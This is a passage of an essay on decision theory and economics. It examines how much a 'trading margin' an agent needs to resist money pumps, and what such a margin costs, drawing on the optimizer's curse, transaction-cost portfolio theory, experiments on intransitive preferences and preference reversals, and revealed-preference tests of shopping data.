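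Shared errors change this calculation. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but 50% of the time if both errors are always in the same direction. When an agent undervalues the mug it holds, all ten swaps look too good by the same amount. Offering more swaps doesn't increase that error, but the agent will still overpay for whichever swap it accepts.

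The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which doesn't make the choice itself a bad one. An agent that picks the best-looking of three equally valuable mugs for free loses nothing. It loses money only if it pays for the extra value it mistakenly sees in that mug, which averages 0.85σ.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with prior expectations before choosing, as the best-guess formula does for a single offer. Their explanation, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, is that an estimate can be unbiased given the true value, but the agent knows the estimate and not the true value when it chooses. It therefore needs a figure that is unbiased given the estimate.

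This adjustment lowers the high estimates without changing their order if every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, but it may change the order if some estimates are noisier than others. In another comment under the same post, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is marked 50, with a very small error. The marks on the other nine have errors equal to the difference between two 20-sided dice, and the highest is 60. The reader had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so exchanging the first box for the one marked 60 would lose five coins. A fixed margin would need to be at least 10 to prevent that exchange, and would also block reliable improvements of 9. A margin that is larger for noisier estimates, as in the single-offer formula, would be better.

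Companies face a version of the problem when they test many changes to a product and launch those that appear to work. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the measured effects of the changes they launch are often too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the objective is to forecast the chosen option's value accurately or to avoid choosing the wrong option. A trading agent has both objectives because it must decide which option to take and how much to pay.

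Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the prior probabilities. I think this is a serious problem for an agent facing an exploiter. A company can estimate its prior from hundreds of past experiments, but an agent that learns its prior from honest traders will use the wrong one when it meets an exploiter, who will try to look like an honest trader.

### Random error and stable error

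So far we have assumed that errors are independent across offers. An error may also be stable, meaning the agent repeats it every time it considers the swap. If the agent averages n estimates of a swap, the standard deviation of the random part of the error falls to σ/√n, but the stable part does not change.

The shopper's cycle of three equally good mugs isn't surprising if she makes an independent error in each comparison. The three errors can be positive or negative in eight equally likely combinations. Two of these produce a cycle, one in each direction, so she will show a cycle in a quarter of her sets of comparisons. If she repeats them many times and averages the results, all three swap values approach zero. If the dean's candidate repeated her comparisons just as often, she would still find values close to $50, $30 and $40. The difference appears only over many rounds, so experiments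 on preference cycles have to repeat their questions.

Random error also tends to inflate the calculated safe margin, because Karp's algorithm selects the largest cycle average and so favours cycles whose errors happen to be high. This is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose the shopper would pay as much for each swap as she would need to be paid to reverse it. The correct margin for her average valuations is zero, but the largest cycle average from one round of comparisons has an expected value of about 0.46σ. Averaging 100 estimates of each swap before running the algorithm reduces this to about 0.046σ.

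An agent may have both kinds of error. A $40 margin protects the candidate when her swap values are fixed. If each of her valuations also has a fresh error with a standard deviation of $20, the dean can set his prices so that the stable cycle uses up $40 of her margin on every leg, and only the rest protects her from noise. A $40 margin then gives her no protection from noise, and he expects $3.40 per offer, as he would from an agent with purely random errors of that size and no margin. She needs an $80 margin to reduce his expected gain to about 7 cents per offer.

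She can lower that figure by thinking longer. If she averages sixteen independent estimates of each swap, her random error falls to $5. A margin of $50 then leaves two standard deviations for random error, and the dean expects to gain less than 2 cents per offer. More estimates would let her lower the margin further, but never below $40, because her preference for rank over small differences in salary would affect every estimate equally.

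## Economic models: the gains a margin gives up

The dean's candidate can't safely lower her margin below $40, but most people who make her offers aren't running a money pump, as the dean is. Because she applies the same margin to their offers, she refuses some that would have made her better off. Her loss depends mainly on the size of her margin relative to the gain from a typical honest trade.

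### The trades an agent refuses

Suppose an agent receives a series of good offers. The true gain from each, after the price, follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, so small gains are more common than large ones. The agent values every offer correctly and accepts only those with a gain above its margin m. We can leave out bad offers because the agent would refuse them with or without a margin.

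A gain exceeds m with probability e^(−m/μ), which gives

**share of good trades missed = 1 − e^(−m/μ).**

In an exponential distribution, the gains above m exceed it by μ on average, whatever m is. The trades the agent accepts are therefore worth m + μ on average. Multiplying this by the share of trades accepted, and dividing by μ, gives the share of the total gain that the agent keeps. The rest is

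**share of total gain lost = 1 − e^(−m/μ)(1 + m/μ).**

| m/μ | Good trades missed | Total gain lost | Average gain from a missed trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 2% | 0.10μ |
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 0.23μ |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 0.42μ |

For example, 100 offers with an average gain of $10 are worth $1,000. An agent with a $2 margin refuses about 18 of them, worth an average of 97 cents each, so it loses about $17.50.

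The candidate's $40 margin costs her less than 2% of her gains if honest offers are worth $200 to her on average, 26% if they average $40, and 91% if they average $10.

### Why a small margin is cheap

A small margin blocks only the least valuable trades. The agent misses about m/μ of the trades. The missed gains are spread almost evenly between zero and m, so they average about m/2. The loss per offer is therefore about m²/(2μ), or (m/μ)²/2 as a share of the average gain. Doubling a small margin roughly quadruples the loss, because the agent misses about twice as many trades and the average missed trade is worth about twice as much. In the $10 example, raising the margin from $1 to $2 raises the loss from 0.5% to 1.8%.

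This square law holds whenever the gains are spread smoothly from zero upwards, not only when they follow an exponential distribution, but the size of the loss depends on how many offers are barely worth taking. If gains were spread evenly between zero and $20, the average would still be $10, but only half as many would be close to zero as under the exponential distribution. A $2 margin would then give up 1% of the total gains.

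The agent must weigh this loss against the protection it gets. Suppose its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $1. Compared with no margin, a $2 margin costs the agent about 19 cents for each good offer it receives and saves about 17 cents on each offer from an exploiter with two equal mugs. A $1 margin costs about 6 cents and saves about 14. If exploiters make half as many offers as honest traders, only the $1 margin saves more than it costs.

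Akerlof and Yellen's (1985) *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* argues that small mistakes can matter to a whole economy even when they barely hurt the people who make them. Suppose a seller's profit is 100 − (p − 10)², where p is her price. She does best at a price of 10, and her loss from any other price is the square of her mistake. Charging 11 costs her 1, but charging 10.1 costs her only 0.01. The effect on everyone else can be proportional to the mistake itself, which is much larger than its square when the mistake is small.

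### Improvements in small steps

A margin can be very expensive when improvements come only in steps smaller than m. Suppose a dealer has 100 mugs, and the agent holds a mug that is worse than any of them. The dealer's first mug is worth 0.9 more than the agent's, and each later mug is worth 0.9 more than the one before. He swaps them for free, but gives each mug only in exchange for the previous one. An agent with a margin of 1 refuses the first swap, so it never gets the chance to make the second. It loses

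100 × 0.9 = 90.

With a margin of 0.89, it would have made every swap and gained all 90. Over 1,000 steps, the larger margin would have made it miss out on gains of 900.

In the exponential model, the agent loses at most m with each refusal. Here, it loses 90 times the margin with one refusal, because that refusal closes off all the later swaps. It would lose the same total if the 100 swaps were unrelated, because each gain is just below the margin and the agent would refuse them all. Similarly, an engineer who adopted only design changes that saved more than $1 a unit would reject 100 changes that saved 90 cents each, and each unit would cost $90 more to make than necessary.

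The refusal rule that keeps an exploiter from leading the agent down a staircase like this one also stops the agent from climbing it.

### Packages, saved offers and periodic reviews

The agent can avoid this loss by judging several steps as one package. Two steps together are worth 1.8, more than its margin of 1, so it can climb the whole staircase in 50 two-step packages. This suits an agent whose margin comes from just-noticeable differences, since it can distinguish the two ends of a long enough package.

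However, the agent has to directly compare what she holds before the package with what she would hold after it. If the candidate instead added up her swap values for A to C, C to B and B to A, she would value the package at $120. Even with a $40 margin, she would pay almost $80 to finish with the contract she already held. A direct comparison gives the correct value of zero, since she starts and finishes with contract A.

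Small offers that don't form a staircase can be saved up. The 18 trades that the agent refused in the $10 example were worth $17.50 together, far more than its $2 margin. Whether it can safely accept them all at once depends on why it has a margin:

- If the margin covers $2 of paperwork, and one set of papers covers all 18 trades, accepting them together gains the agent $15.50.
- If the margin allows for independent random errors of $1, the errors partly cancel. The total has a standard deviation of only $4.24, so even a margin of two standard deviations, or $8.49, lets the package through. This assumes that nobody selected the offers because the agent was likely to overvalue them.
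- If the margin allows for stable errors of up to $2 that may all point the same way, the package needs a margin of $36. The agent should refuse it, as it refused the separate offers.

An agent that ignored the last case would be vulnerable to the earlier trick of combining a cycle of mugs with a cycle of pens. Saving up also works only if the other traders keep their offers open.

An agent that uses periodic reviews ignores individual offers. At each review, it compares its whole holding with the best one it could reach and switches if the gain exceeds m. If its valuations are accurate, each review leaves it at most m below the best available option, however many small improvements it has skipped. Suppose the dealer brings out a new mug every week and lets the agent skip directly to the latest one. An agent that reviews its holding every ten weeks gains 9 at each review and is on average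 about 4 behind the best mug. An agent that compares each new mug only with the previous one never switches and is 90 behind after 100 weeks.

Research on investment suggests that investors can lose little by reviewing their portfolios infrequently. Rogers (2001), in *The relaxed investor and parameter uncertainty*, found that an investor who can change her portfolio only at fixed intervals typically loses little from that restriction, and usually loses more from uncertainty about the model's parameters. Driessen and Kuiper (2017), in *Rebalancing for long-term investors*, put a passive investor's loss from a suboptimal rebalancing schedule at no more than about 0.3% of initial wealth, or $300 on a $100,000 portfolio. For that figure, they assumed that returns are unpredictable and ignored trading costs. We can infer little from it about the staircase, where the best option moves further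 away every week, because a portfolio drifts in both directions around a target and some of the drift corrects itself.

### Investors who pay to trade

Investors also refuse small improvements when trading costs them money. Constantinides's 1986 paper *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* found that they respond to large costs by trading much less often and in much smaller amounts. As a result they hold slightly the wrong mix of assets, but this reduces their welfare only a little.

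*Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (Davis and Norman, 1990) derives the best policy for an investor who has a bank account and one stock, and who pays a fixed percentage of the value of every trade. She should not trade while the balance between stock and cash stays within a certain range, called the no-trade region. At the edges of that region, she should trade just enough to stay inside it.

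Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, explain how wide the region should be. Let Δ be its width and λ the cost per dollar traded. A wider region lets the portfolio drift further from its target, and the resulting loss grows with Δ² because welfare is nearly flat around the best mix. A narrower region makes the investor trade more, because the portfolio spends more of its time near the edges, and the amount she trades grows with 1/Δ. If C₁ and C₂ are constants, her total loss is

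**C₁Δ² + C₂λ/Δ.**

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2C₁Δ³ = C₂λ, so the best width is proportional to λ^(1/3). Substituting this back gives a total loss of 3C₁Δ², which is proportional to λ^(2/3). If the cost rises eightfold, the region doubles in width and the loss quadruples.

Even a small trading cost justifies a wide no-trade region. Suppose the investor wants 60% of her wealth in stock, expected returns don't change over time, and her risk aversion is 3 on the scale economists commonly use. With a 1% trading cost, under the formula given by Muhle-Karbe and colleagues, she should leave the portfolio alone until stock falls to about 53% or rises to about 67%. The width of this range is proportional to the cube root of the cost, so a cost a thousandth as large would make the range a tenth as wide. Martin and Schöneborn (2011), in *Mean Reversion Pays, but Costs*, found the same cube-root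 rule for a trader who buys an asset when its price is well below its usual level and sells when it is well above. He needs a buffer before each trade, or he pays too much of his profit in trading costs.

A fixed fee per trade is closer to a trading margin, because m doesn't depend on the size of the trade either. The investor should then return to her target whenever she trades. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) explains that the portfolio takes a time proportional to Δ² to reach the edge again, so the number of trades is proportional to 1/Δ². The total loss is C₁Δ² + C₂λ/Δ², where λ is now the fee. The width that minimizes this loss is proportional to λ^(1/4), and the minimum loss is proportional to λ^(1/2).

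The exponents also change when a rule keeps the investor away from the mix she wants. Suppose she wants 60% in stock but may hold at most 50%. Her welfare falls steadily as her holding drops below 50%, so a small drift lowers it by an amount proportional to Δ instead of Δ². *Portfolio Selection with Small Transaction Costs and Binding Portfolio Constraints* (2012) finds that both the width and the loss then grow with λ^(1/2).

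| Investor's situation | Width of region grows with | Loss grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage cost | λ^(1/3) | λ^(2/3) |
| Fixed fee per trade | λ^(1/4) | λ^(1/2) |
| Percentage cost and a binding limit on holdings | λ^(1/2) | λ^(1/2) |

*Asymptotic methods for transaction costs* (2024) describes another exception, an investor who doesn't mind risk. Her loss is of a similar order to the width of the region, whereas in many other problems the loss is much smaller. Losses can also be much greater when expected returns change over time, because an investor then has to trade to keep up with a moving target. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues show that investors lose a substantial amount when they can't do so cheaply.

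These investors have good reason to refuse small improvements, because each trade costs them money. With a percentage cost and the best region, C₂λ/Δ is exactly twice C₁Δ², so two thirds of the loss is money spent on trading and one third comes from holding the wrong mix. *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs* (2013) finds the same split across many kinds of assets and preferences. If the cost is a small tax on trades, the government therefore collects two thirds of the investor's loss as revenue, and nobody receives the other third.

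When there is no trading cost (λ = 0), the best no-trade region has zero width, and an investor who imposes a margin of width Δ on herself loses C₁Δ². She saves no fees in return, so the margin is worthwhile only if it prevents enough bad trades.

An agent may face a real trading cost and also impose a margin on itself. Suppose each trade in the $10 example carries a $4 fee. The trades still worth making gain the agent $10 on average after the fee, so adding a $2 margin costs it 1.8% of the remaining gains, the same percentage as without the fee.

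### Losses to trading partners

A refused trade also costs the other person their share of the gain. If both sides always gain equally, they lose the same percentage of their gains. But suppose a shopkeeper makes $3 on every sale, whatever the customer gains. A customer with a $2 margin and an average gain of $10 refuses 18 out of 100 good purchases. She loses about $17.50 in total, and the shopkeeper loses about $54.

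For small margins, the shopkeeper's loss grows in proportion to m, while the customer's grows with m². Akerlof and Yellen were concerned with this difference. The customer may lose too little from her margin to bother correcting it, even though other people lose much more. If the shopkeeper knew which sales he was about to lose, he could save them by cutting his price by up to $2, and would still make at least $1 on each.

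*Irrationality-proofness* (Mandler 2013) shows that even one irrational agent can make a competitive market inefficient, meaning that some change could help someone without hurting anyone else. The rational agents still can't achieve such an improvement for themselves using only their own resources. So if a margin causes the inefficiency, the shopkeeper can't recover the missing gains by trading only with his rational customers, and needs the customer with the margin to trade too.

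Agents miss more good trades when both have margins than when only one does. Suppose prices are fixed and each side's gain is independent of the other's, with an average of $10. If one side has a $2 margin, the pair misses 18% of its good trades. If both do, the pair misses 33%, and each agent loses about 20% of its possible gains. Almost all of that loss comes from the other side's margin, since an agent's own margin reduces its gains by less than 2%.

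Negotiation makes the loss much smaller. If the two sides can set any price, a trade needs a total gain of only $2 to satisfy one margin, or $4 to satisfy both. If the total gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $20, one margin costs the pair 0.5% of their total gain, and two margins cost 1.8%.

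## Laboratory experiments: how strong people's preference cycles are

The cost of a margin depends on its size, and the size people need depends on how strong their preference cycles are. Psychologists have looked for such cycles since the 1950s, but most experiments record only which option a person chooses, not how much the person would pay for it.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked Harvard students to choose between pairs of these gambles, which pay nothing if the player loses:

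| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. A student could easily tell $5.00 from $4.75, but would find it harder to tell 7/24 of a disc from 8/24. Tversky therefore expected some students to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff. The gap in probability between a and e is four times the gap between neighbours, so he expected the same students to notice it and choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. These preferences follow a lexicographic semiorder, like those of Gustafsson's coffee drinker, but with probability in place of taste.

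Tversky first gave 18 students a short test. He invited back the eight who chose by payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had preference cycles, and for five of them Tversky rejected transitivity at the 5% significance level. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%.

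In an interview afterwards, one student said he chose the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen passed a similar selection test, and Tversky gave each of them five new applicants, spaced to suit that student's apparent threshold. Of the possible groups of three applicants, 31% formed a cycle. Tversky estimated that students with transitive but noisy preferences would have produced 20%, and pure guessing would produce 25%. The students did not put prices on the applicants, so the experiment does not show how large these cycles were in money.

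### Putting a price on the cycles

Tversky's first experiment didn't measure the strength of preferences in money either. A student who would pay a tenth of a cent for each swap could make the same choices as one who would pay 20 cents. But the gambles were small, and we can work out what the cycle would be worth under a simple assumption.

Suppose a student ignores the difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and values all other swaps by their effect on expected value. Moving from b to a then seems to add 25 cents with a chance of about 7.5/24, so the student values it at about 8 cents. To the student, the four steps from e back to a are worth 37.5 cents in total, and moving from a to e is worth another 37.5 cents. An exploiter who can pay as well as charge could take almost 75 cents in five trades. The student would need a margin of 15 cents, or about 9% of a typical gamble's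 value, to stop this exploiter. A margin of 10 cents would stop an exploiter who can only charge.

A student who also ignored differences of two steps would need a larger margin, 25 cents, because the exploiter could skip b and d and take the same 75 cents in three trades.

Tversky also gave the short test to 36 new students, using the original gambles and two variations. The last column of this table shows the margin a student would need if he ignored only the differences between neighbours:

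| Gambles | Students who passed the test | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 of 36 | 15 cents |
| Probabilities twice as far apart | 6 of 36 | 30 cents |
| Lower payoffs, only 10 cents apart | 8 of 36 | 12 cents |

When ignoring the probabilities would have cost twice as much, fewer than half as many students appeared to do it. This is some evidence that cycles become rarer as they become more expensive. It isn't conclusive, because a student could be counted as ignoring the probabilities after choosing on payoff in only three of the four neighbouring pairs, which doesn't complete the cycle.

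The choice frequencies also measure how strong a student's preferences are, but relative to the size of his random errors. Suppose the errors are normal and independent, with standard deviation σ. A student then chooses his preferred gamble 75% of the time if the swap is worth 0.67σ to him, and 85% of the time if it is worth 1.04σ. By this measure, the first student's five swap values average 0.93σ, and no other cycle among his choices has a higher average. He would need a margin of 0.93σ for the stable cycle and perhaps another 2σ for the errors, so the errors would account for about two thirds of his margin. The dean's candidate, with errors of $20, had a cycle average of 2σ.

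### Frequencies that look circular

This estimate assumes that the student's underlying preferences stay the same from week to week. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that they might change, and that changing preferences can look circular even if they are never circular at any one time.

They imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. She chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. By Tversky's measure this is a preference cycle. In fact she always picks the place closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

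| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

Her preferences are transitive every day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. Let P(xy) be the share of occasions on which the person chooses x over y. Whenever someone ranks x above y and y above z, they must also rank x above z. The first two preferences must occur together at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1 of the time, so

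**P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.**

Jim's adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90%, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70%. These choices show no violation on Tversky's measure, but they fail the new test because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. With five or fewer options, any frequencies that satisfy every inequality of this kind fit some mixture of rankings.

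Regenwetter and colleagues found few data sets that failed by more than chance could explain:

| Source of the choices | Data sets | Significant failures |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, pooling many people's choices | 107 | 4 |
| Tversky's selected students | 8 | 1 |
| Their own experiment | 54 | 2 |

For their own experiment they recruited 18 students without a selection test. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's, with payoffs raised to between $22.40 and $28; one in which every gamble had an expected value of $8.80; and one with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two failed the test of transitivity, both from the same student. A test at the 5% level can reject up to one in twenty data sets even if everyone's preferences are transitive, so two failures in 54 are no evidence of cycles.

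However, a person with a weak but stable cycle would also pass. If someone's three swaps round a cycle are each worth 0.43σ, they will choose in the direction of the cycle two thirds of the time, like Jim's adviser, and no amount of data would make them fail. In simulations, Regenwetter and colleagues' test detected 77% of cases, but they simulated only frequencies that break the inequalities. Their results are therefore evidence against strong cycles, but much weaker evidence against cycles smaller than a person's ordinary errors.

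Failing the test doesn't prove that a person has a cycle either. Suppose someone always prefers x to y, y to z, and x to z, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time in the first two pairs and 25% of the time in the third. Then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which breaks the inequality. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objected to the idea that a person draws a new ranking for every choice, and compared it with a rival approach. In the models he has used elsewhere, a person keeps one set of preferences throughout a session and makes occasional errors.

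Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have produced conflicting results. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy over his findings to his statistical analysis, which did not allow each student to have a different true order of preference. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment and two later ones failed to reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, report on six replications in which many individuals broke Tversky's criterion in predictable ways. Results also depend heavily on the model researchers fit. When two teams reanalysed the choices of the same 30 people, one found that models allowing intransitivity best described seven of them, and the other found that such a model fitted 14 well.

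All these tests record only which option people prefer, not how much more they would pay for it. But the dispute matters for how an agent should protect itself. An exploiter could charge Jim's adviser to change her booking every time she teaches in a new building, but she would get a shorter walk in return, while a gambler whose tastes change for no reason would get nothing. Averaging many valuations would remove the gambler's cycle, as it removes random error, but it would not remove a stable cycle.

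### Using response times to rule out noise

People choose faster and make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use this relationship to separate stable preferences from noise without assuming any particular pattern of errors.

On each occasion, they suppose, a person perceives some advantage V of x over y. The person chooses x if V is positive and y if V is negative, and decides faster the further V is from zero. V varies from one occasion to the next, and its average is the strength of the underlying preference. They want to know whether that average is positive. For any random quantity with an average,

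**average of V = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.**

The choices a person makes before a given deadline are those in which V is further from zero than some level s. If x is chosen more often than y before every possible deadline, the expression in brackets is positive at every s, so the average is positive too. An overall majority for x isn't enough, because a few quick, confident choices of y could outweigh many slow choices of x.

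This also answers the objection about changing preferences. If a person has a utility function on every occasion, even a different one each time, the average advantage of x over y is the difference between their average utilities. These differences sum to zero around a cycle, so they can't all be positive. A cycle that passes the response-time test on every leg therefore can't come from a mixture of transitive preferences.

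Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with simple lotteries. In Kalenscher et al. (2010), 30 people chose 20 times between each pair of lotteries while lying in a brain scanner. In Davis-Stober et al. (2015), 60 people each made 960 choices.

One of Kalenscher's subjects chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But the subject also chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60% of trials. This subject favored the higher probability when the two lotteries were close and the higher payoff when they were further apart, the reverse of Tversky's students. The response times confirmed all three preferences. Another subject's choices formed a cycle with frequencies of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times did not confirm the last preference, so noise could explain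 that cycle.

| | Davis-Stober's experiment | Kalenscher's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles by Tversky's measure that response times confirm | 19% | 40% |
| Closed chains with every preference confirmed that turn out to be circular | 19% | 14% |

These figures are averages across subjects. The cycles in the first row that response times don't confirm may still be real, because the test leaves at least one preference undecided in each. Some of the confirmed cycles could be due to chance, because the theorem concerns a person's true response times, and the experimenters had at most a few dozen choices per pair from which to estimate them.

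In the most common confirmed cycles, a person repeatedly accepts slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepts a much worse chance for much more money and is back at the start. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues distinguish this from intransitive indifference, because the person does prefer the new option at each small step. A margin therefore has to exceed the cycle average, not just the person's random errors.

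Tversky had proposed a model in which a person can have cycles of this kind without ignoring any difference. The person compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. If an advantage isn't proportional to the difference behind it, many small differences can count for more or less than one large difference of the same total size. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if every conversion is proportional.

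The response-time test shows which option a person prefers on average, but not by how much money. Response times also give a rough idea of strength, since faster choices suggest stronger preferences. In 54% of the apparent cycles in Davis-Stober's experiment, and 90% of those in Kalenscher's, every choice was faster on average than that person's median. Many of these people were therefore not close to indifference, at least compared with their other choices. But Kalenscher's subjects received only one euro for every 100 experimental dollars, so the lotteries were worth about €1.45 to €1.64. Even if the preferences in a cycle were strong compared with the person's others, they might be worth only a few cents.

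Response times may eventually help measure that amount. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) cites several studies, including one by Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), that use response times to learn about willingness to pay. To convert seconds into a trading margin, an experimenter would also need to know how quickly the same person accepts or refuses swaps at known prices.

### Preference reversals and money pumps

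In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the rejected bet. Experiments on these reversals come closer to measuring a margin because subjects name prices.

In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein questioned a student about two bets. Bet A gives an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise loses 150. Bet B gives a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise loses 100. Their expected values are almost equal, at 385 and 386 points. The student chose B all three times he compared them. He priced B at 400 points each time, but A at 500, 650 and then 550.

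Lichtenstein talks him through a money pump:

1. He pays 550 points for bet A.
2. He exchanges A for B, which he prefers, at no charge.
3. He sells B back to her for 401 points.

He now has no bet, as at the start, and is 149 points worse off. He has lost just under 50 points per trade.

The margin he needs follows from the cycle average. Buying A is worth 550 points to him, and giving up B is worth −400. Let v be what he would pay to exchange A for B, which Lichtenstein did not ask. The three swap values add up to 150 + v, so

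**safe margin = 50 + v/3.**

If he would pay almost nothing for the exchange, a margin of 50 points, about 13% of either bet's expected value, is enough. If he would pay 60 points, he needs a margin of 70. His price for A also varies. With v at zero, his lowest price for A implies a margin of 33 points and his highest implies 83. Even his lowest price for A is well above his price for B, so his inconsistency is larger than the variation in his prices.

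After one round he saw how he could lose money, but he didn't discover which of his answers was wrong. He laughed and asked how many times they were going to go through it, but still said he would be happier playing B. He thought he might lower his price for A, though he didn't believe the bet was worth as little as 399 points, the highest whole-number price that would remove the contradiction.

One explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little for the chance of losing. The amount matters less when they choose between two bets, so they give A a high price but choose the other bet. An agent with this problem may not need a large margin, because it could price both bets and always choose the one with the higher price. This would remove the reversal even if the prices were poor estimates.

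Economists were reluctant to accept these results. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in their 1979 paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, to discredit the psychologists' work. They conclude that the inconsistency, taken at face value, is deeper than a lack of transitivity, because it suggests that people aren't maximising anything.

Later evidence suggests that it matters whether people see the results of their bets. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that stable preferences with random errors can't explain reversals when the gambles are purely hypothetical, but might explain them when the experimenters play the gambles out, even without paying anyone. An experiment with hypothetical bets may therefore exaggerate how much of a person's inconsistency is stable, and so how large a margin the person needs.

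Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, and Chu and Chu (1990) ran money pumps on their subjects. In many experiments with repeated markets, reversals become less frequent or less systematic as people gain experience. However, part of this evidence comes from experiments with money pumps, and people may not lose money so directly for contradicting themselves in ordinary markets. A count of reversals also doesn't measure the size of the remaining gaps between prices, which determines the margin.

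If people learn this quickly, they may lose more from a permanent margin than they would from the pump. Suppose Lichtenstein's student adopts a 50-point margin, and honest offers would gain him an average of 100 points each. In the exponential model, he gives up about 9 points per offer by refusing small gains. After 17 offers, he has lost more than the 149 points he would have lost in one round of the pump. The margin would be more worthwhile if he had to relearn the lesson with every new pair of bets.

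## Choice records: the size of inconsistencies in purchases and in language models

A shopping receipt records both what a household chose and what the alternatives would have cost, whereas most experiments on preference cycles record only the choice. If a household buys one basket of food when it could have had another for $10 less, the first basket must have been worth at least $10 more to it. Economists use such comparisons to find cycles in ordinary purchases and estimate how much money the cycles involve.

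### Two trips to the shop

Suppose apples cost $3 a pound in January and oranges cost $2. A shopper spends $100 on 20 pounds of each. In February, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $3, and she spends $100 on 10 pounds of apples and 30 pounds of oranges.

| | Cost in January | Cost in February |
|---|---|---|
| January basket (20 apples, 20 oranges) | **$100** | $80 |
| February basket (10 apples, 30 oranges) | $90 | **$100** |

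In January, a shopper could have bought her February basket for $10 less than the basket she chose, and in February she could have bought her January basket for $20 less. Her choices form a two-leg preference cycle, because in January she valued the January basket at least $10 more than the February one, and in February she valued the February basket at least $20 more. If she held both valuations at once, an exploiter could take almost $30 from her each round by trading her one basket for the other and back again.

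The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, excludes cycles like this one. Write pⁱ·xʲ for the cost of basket j at the prices of purchase i. A purchase reveals that the shopper likes her basket at least as much as any other that cost no more at the time. GARP says that these comparisons must never contradict each other:

**If p¹·x¹ ≥ p¹·x², p²·x² ≥ p²·x³, and so on up to xⁿ, then pⁿ·xⁿ must not be greater than pⁿ·x¹.**

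The fruit shopper fails with n = 2, because $100 is more than $90 in January and $100 is more than $80 in February.

In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) prove S. N. Afriat's theorem that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it could have been produced by a utility function for which a slightly better basket always exists. Without that condition, a utility function could explain any set of purchases, because a shopper who valued all baskets equally could buy anything.

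### The weakest leg and the average

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. Economists most often measure the size of a failure with the critical cost-efficiency index, or CCEI. They shrink every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and count her as rejecting only the baskets she could have bought with this smaller amount. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e that remove the violations.

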